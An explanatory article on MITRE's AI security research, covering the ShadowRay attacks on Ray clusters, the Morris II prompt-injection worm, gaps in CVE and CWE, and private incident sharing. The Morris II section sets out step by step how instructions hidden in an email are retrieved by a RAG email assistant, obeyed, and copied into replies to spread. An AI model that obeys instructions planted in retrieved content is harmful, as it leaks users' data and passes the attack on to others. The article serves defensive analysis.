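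ART is in better shape than the two tools above it. In June 2026, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page listed a latest release from July 2025 and about 27,700 downloads a month. However, in May 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published serious flaws in one of ART's optional components. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* describes one in which ART runs user-supplied text as Python code without any checks, essentially the same mistake MathGPT's developers made. The flaw affects every version through the July 2025 release.

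## From the 2024 DEF CON keynote to the 2025 NIST talk: collecting evidence of real attacks

In 2023 Liaghati argued from a handful of cases. By 2024 she was also speaking about the shortage of cases. She gave the August keynote at DEF CON, "Poison, injection, evasion, oh my! Grounding AI security threats in data driven reality". According to the abstract AI Village published beforehand, she would talk about collecting data on real incidents, about vulnerabilities that CVE and CWE do not cover, and about countermeasures.

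She returned to the subject on the Resilient Cyber podcast in September. In the summary of the episode, *S6E30*, the host says real case studies cut through the hype. The host also mentions tabletop exercises with industry leaders and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency. One aim was to work out how organisations should share information after an AI incident. The advance synopsis of Liaghati's November talk in Melbourne also lists incident data, along with a NATO research group open to partner countries such as Australia.

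The slides from Liaghati and Baker's December webinar (2024) are the fullest record of this period. They feature two newer attacks, ShadowRay and Morris II.

### ShadowRay, step by step

Ray is free software that spreads AI work, such as training a large model, across a group of machines called a cluster. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users. People send work to a cluster through the Jobs API, an interface that runs the commands it receives. In 2023 the interface did not check who sent a command, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control page over the network could run anything on the cluster.

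Oligo Security disclosed the campaign in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*. The attackers looked for clusters with a control page open to the internet, which some ready-made set-up files could cause by default, and submitted their own jobs. Some jobs copied scrambled passwords, and others opened a connection back to the attackers that let them run commands on the victim's machine. Oligo found such connections or cryptocurrency-mining software on most of the clusters it identified. The machines also held database passwords and access keys for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe.

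Oligo disclosed the campaign on 26 March 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. The earliest miner Oligo had found dated from February 2024, but network records suggested that the attacks might have begun in September 2023.

Security researchers had reported the missing check to Anyscale in late 2023, as one of five flaws in Ray. The company fixed the other four but disputed this one, CVE-2023-48022. In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run code on request, so a person who can already reach the cluster gains no extra power from the flaw, and that the surrounding network should keep strangers out. Anyscale also worried that a built-in login would give users only "the facade of security", but it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login.

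The argument works for a cluster behind a firewall, but many users did not put theirs behind one. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the Jobs API. Many scanning tools also skip disputed CVE entries, so those users got no warning, which is why Oligo called the flaw a "shadow vulnerability". NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks it as disputed, and adds that customers can turn on token authentication, a form of login, from version 2.52.0.

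### Where the billion dollars came from

The webinar slide on ShadowRay lists an "estimated financial impact over $1 Billion" as of March 2024, with a note that the figure would probably be much higher by December. The figure comes from Oligo, which estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars. Oligo did not measure anyone's losses or publish its calculation. The only price it quotes is Amazon's top rate for renting a machine with graphics processors, $858,480 a year. At that rate, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year.

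The figure's meaning shifted as MITRE staff repeated it. The September 2024 post *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), which Liaghati co-wrote, gave almost $1 billion as the amount users had to pay for hijacked machines and computing time. By December, MITRE staff were describing a "financial impact" of "over" $1 billion.

The true losses may still have been large, since a stolen database password can cost a company far more than a month of stolen computing, but nobody has published a total. According to the same slides, the Shanghai fraudsters stole $77 million from the tax authority, but that sum seems to be the face value of their invoices. Both examples would be just as instructive without the dollar figures, and omitting them would better suit a talk meant to replace hype with data.

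### An attack on AI, or on a server?

MITRE lists ShadowRay in both of its catalogues. The ATT&CK entry, MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), breaks the campaign into ten techniques, including exploiting a public-facing application, stealing password hashes and hijacking computing power. All ten come from ATT&CK's list for ordinary business networks. A company that had left any other powerful server open to the internet could have suffered the same attack.

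There are still reasons to include it in ATLAS. Oligo thought the attackers chose these machines partly because graphics processors were expensive and hard to get. The victims had so many because of their AI work. Whoever controls a training cluster can also steal the model or tamper with it. Oligo warned of both, but it documented only mining, remote control and credential theft.

Liaghati has always spoken of "AI-enabled systems", and ShadowRay counts as an attack on those. It is good evidence that criminals attack the computers on which AI runs, but it provides no evidence about whether they can manipulate a model, so it does little to justify the "poison, injection, evasion" in the keynote's title.

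### Morris II, step by step

Morris II does involve a model. Researchers created it as a demonstration and named it after the Morris worm of 1988. It targets an email assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before writing a reply, the assistant searches a store of past emails for relevant passages and gives them to the language model along with the new message.

As Liaghati and Baker describe the attack, it needs no action from the user:

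1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the model, and the assistant files it with the rest of the mail.
2. When the assistant later prepares an automatic reply, its search brings up the attacker's email as background.
3. The model follows the instructions. In the demonstration it leaked personal information, but the attacker could choose another task.
4. The model also copies the instructions into its reply. The recipient's assistant files that reply, and the process starts again there.

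The fourth step makes the attack a worm, and MITRE added a technique to ATLAS for it, LLM Prompt Self-Replication. The worm spreads only if the recipient has a similar assistant, the search selects the malicious email, and the assistant sends replies without a person's approval. An organisation can stop the spread by removing any one of these conditions, and requiring approval is probably the easiest way.

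ShadowRay had real victims but did not depend on any weakness specific to AI, while Morris II exploited such a weakness in an experiment. The webinar slides make the difference clear by labelling ShadowRay an incident and Morris II an exercise.

In September 2025, Liaghati gave a talk for NIST, scheduled in the last slot of an afternoon on supply-chain security, at the same time as a talk on microelectronics (NIST, 2025). According to the short description, her examples of "recent malicious attacks" included one on AI workloads that was "not part of the actual model" and one on generative AI that needed no user interaction. These are very probably ShadowRay and Morris II. If so, the description calls Morris II a malicious attack and no longer labels it a laboratory demonstration, though the wording may be NIST's.

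### What CVE and CWE leave out

The DEF CON abstract links the gaps in CVE and CWE to open-source models and data but gives no example. Other MITRE material from the same months suggests what she had in mind. A CVE entry normally describes a flaw in a particular product, which its maker can fix. Colter and colleagues mention researchers at HiddenLayer who hid ransomware inside a copy of ResNet18, an open-source image-recognition model. The danger is in the altered copy, and the original model has no bug to fix.

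Another case study on the webinar slides, ChatGPT Package Hallucination, is about a chatbot that recommends software packages that do not exist. An attacker can collect the invented names, publish malicious packages under them and wait for developers to install them on the chatbot's advice. It would be hard to say which product has the flaw.

MITRE was trying to narrow the gaps. By December 2024, a working group was preparing blog posts on which AI flaws belong in CVE. CWE had added an entry for software that fails to check a generative model's output, and an example of prompt injection under an older entry on command injection. For flaws in models themselves, the slides propose an AI Risk Database inspired by VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files. A tester could examine a model with Dioptra, NIST's free testing platform, and submit the results to the database. Much of this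 was still only planned, and Liaghati and Baker asked their audience for ideas.

The flaw behind ShadowRay had a CVE number and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but the CVE programme does not rule on who is right when a vendor disputes an entry. In 2025, after Anyscale had added an optional login but left it switched off by default, the security company VulnCheck registered that default as a new vulnerability. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry was then withdrawn at the request of MITRE, in its role as an authority within the CVE programme. The stated reasons were that the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and that the entry conflicted with the existing one.

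MITRE treats attacks through this opening as a leading AI incident, although the CVE programme, which it helps to run, declined to list the default setting as a flaw. The two positions are compatible because CVE records defects in products, while ATLAS records what attackers do. A design that is defensible in principle can still lead to thousands of break-ins, which is probably the best argument for collecting incidents separately, whether or not CVE's scope changes.

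### Sharing incidents in private

MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative on 2 October 2024. The initiative came out of Secure AI, a project with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. In the announcement, MITRE (2024) compared the initiative with CVE and with an aviation safety database that MITRE runs. The initiative accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks, so it covers more than the ATLAS matrix.

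Anyone can submit a report through a public website. Colter and colleagues list the useful information: the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. The reports follow STIX, a standard format that lets security teams exchange threat information between their tools. MITRE stores them in a protected database under a data-sharing agreement, then shares anonymised versions with a "trusted community". Organisations that submit an incident are considered for membership.

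In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, Liaghati said she wanted the initiative to give organisations "at-scale data" from beyond their own operations, so that they could decide which risks to deal with first. She said anonymity would protect them from reputational damage, and that MITRE required few fields to make reporting easier. The drawback is that reports with many blank fields are hard to compare.

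Removing names may not be enough to hide a victim's identity. MITRE promises "sanitized" data, but the published descriptions don't explain what it removes. A report about an attack on the face check on a city's tax portal would identify the victim to most people in the field, and removing enough detail to prevent that could make the report useless to anyone defending a similar system.

Companies may also stay silent because they do not know they were attacked. Some ShadowRay victims had apparently been compromised for months when Oligo, an outsider, contacted them. Better records can help companies notice such attacks, which a reporting form cannot do. At Intel's urging, the Secure AI project added the logging of AI model access to the ATLAS mitigations.

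The number of reports the initiative has collected is unknown. Neither the launch announcement nor the webinar slides give one, and the slides show only a "notional" dashboard. Their figure of more than 150 organisations counts those involved in ATLAS as a whole. Cunningham and Dotter's May 2026 review of the Secure AI project describes new ways to contribute to the public catalogue and a first "rapid response" report on an emerging incident, but it does not mention the sharing initiative. The initiative may be working well among its members, but outsiders cannot check this or use its data to settle the questions that Liaghati raised in public.

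Liaghati told IT Brew that MITRE was "excited" about a bill that a US House committee had recently approved. The bill would direct NIST to add AI flaws to the national vulnerability database and study voluntary incident reporting. She said there were enough problems for everyone to work on "different pieces".

### Counting the public cases

The first seventeen case studies in MITRE's public catalogue (July 2026 data file) cover events from March 2016 to January 2023, just before Liaghati's RSA Conference panel. Twelve are exercises and five are incidents.

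One of the five is doubtful. In 2020, researchers at the security company spiderSilk found that anyone could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, and access the company's passwords and 70,000 video samples. ATLAS labels this an incident, but it does not meet Liaghati's definition of one, "Malicious Attack by an Adversary".

Three of the remaining four are familiar: the Shanghai fraud, the corruption of the chatbot Tay and the malicious PyTorch component. In the fourth, someone uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal. Some copies could not run but still counted as members of the family, which could mislead any detector trained on them. This case comes closest to an attack on machine learning, but the attacker made the copies with an existing tool. None of the four required the attacker to work out how a model reached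 its decisions.

In ten of the twelve exercises, by contrast, researchers set out to fool a machine-learning model or plant a hidden backdoor in one. So before 2023, as Liaghati told the RSA audience, advanced attacks were known to work, but the malicious attackers on record were not using them. The numbers are very small, though, and the contrast partly reflects researchers' choice of technically interesting targets.

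ATLAS added its maturity grades for techniques in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the exact definitions:

| Label | Evidence required | Example in the July 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting | Reading a victim's technical blogs to plan an attack |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI-enabled system | Collecting datasets like those the victim uses |
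| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident | Acquiring public AI artefacts of any kind |

The labels let a security team prioritize techniques with real victims, and the ATLAS website now has a filter for this. But a single incident is enough for "Realized", so the label doesn't show how common a technique is. A broad technique can also have a higher grade than its parts. For example, collecting datasets is one way of acquiring public artefacts but has a lower grade.

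### Whether attackers improved

Liaghati predicted in 2023 that attackers would move beyond simple methods. The best test of this so far is a second campaign against Ray, which used the same flaw as the first. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) attributed the second campaign to new attackers and thought it might have begun in September 2024. Both work for Oligo, which sells protection for such systems, but they published much of the attackers' code and commands.

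The new group was more careful. It limited its mining to about 60% of a machine's processors, disguised its programs as parts of the operating system and hid its use of graphics processors from Ray's monitoring. Infected machines fetched updates every 15 minutes from an account on GitLab, a site where programmers store code. When GitLab closed the account, the group moved to GitHub within days. Some of its code still contained the tidy explanatory comments typical of a language model. The malware also used Ray's scheduling system to spread through a cluster, and Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the campaign as self-propagating. It was a worm-like attack on AI systems, but it spread through unprotected servers rather than through self-copying prompts like those of Morris II.

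The prediction is partly right. These attackers hid better and were better organised than their predecessors, but they got in through the same open interface and did not need to deceive or alter a model. Cost alone does not explain why criminals don't attack the models themselves, since Colter and colleagues cite researchers who extracted more than 10,000 pieces of ChatGPT's training data for $200 in fees. Criminals can turn stolen computing power into money at once, but they would have to find a buyer for scraps of training data.

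The campaign also offers evidence about why attackers improve. Press accounts of the 2023 panel had differed on whether Liaghati expected them to improve because of better defences or growing profits. Defences around Ray had, if anything, become worse. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand, although some were decoys and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. Rival gangs were deleting each other's mining software so they could use the same processors. The new group evidently cared about avoiding detection, so some owners must have been watching, but competition for a growing supply of expensive hardware explains more of its behaviour.
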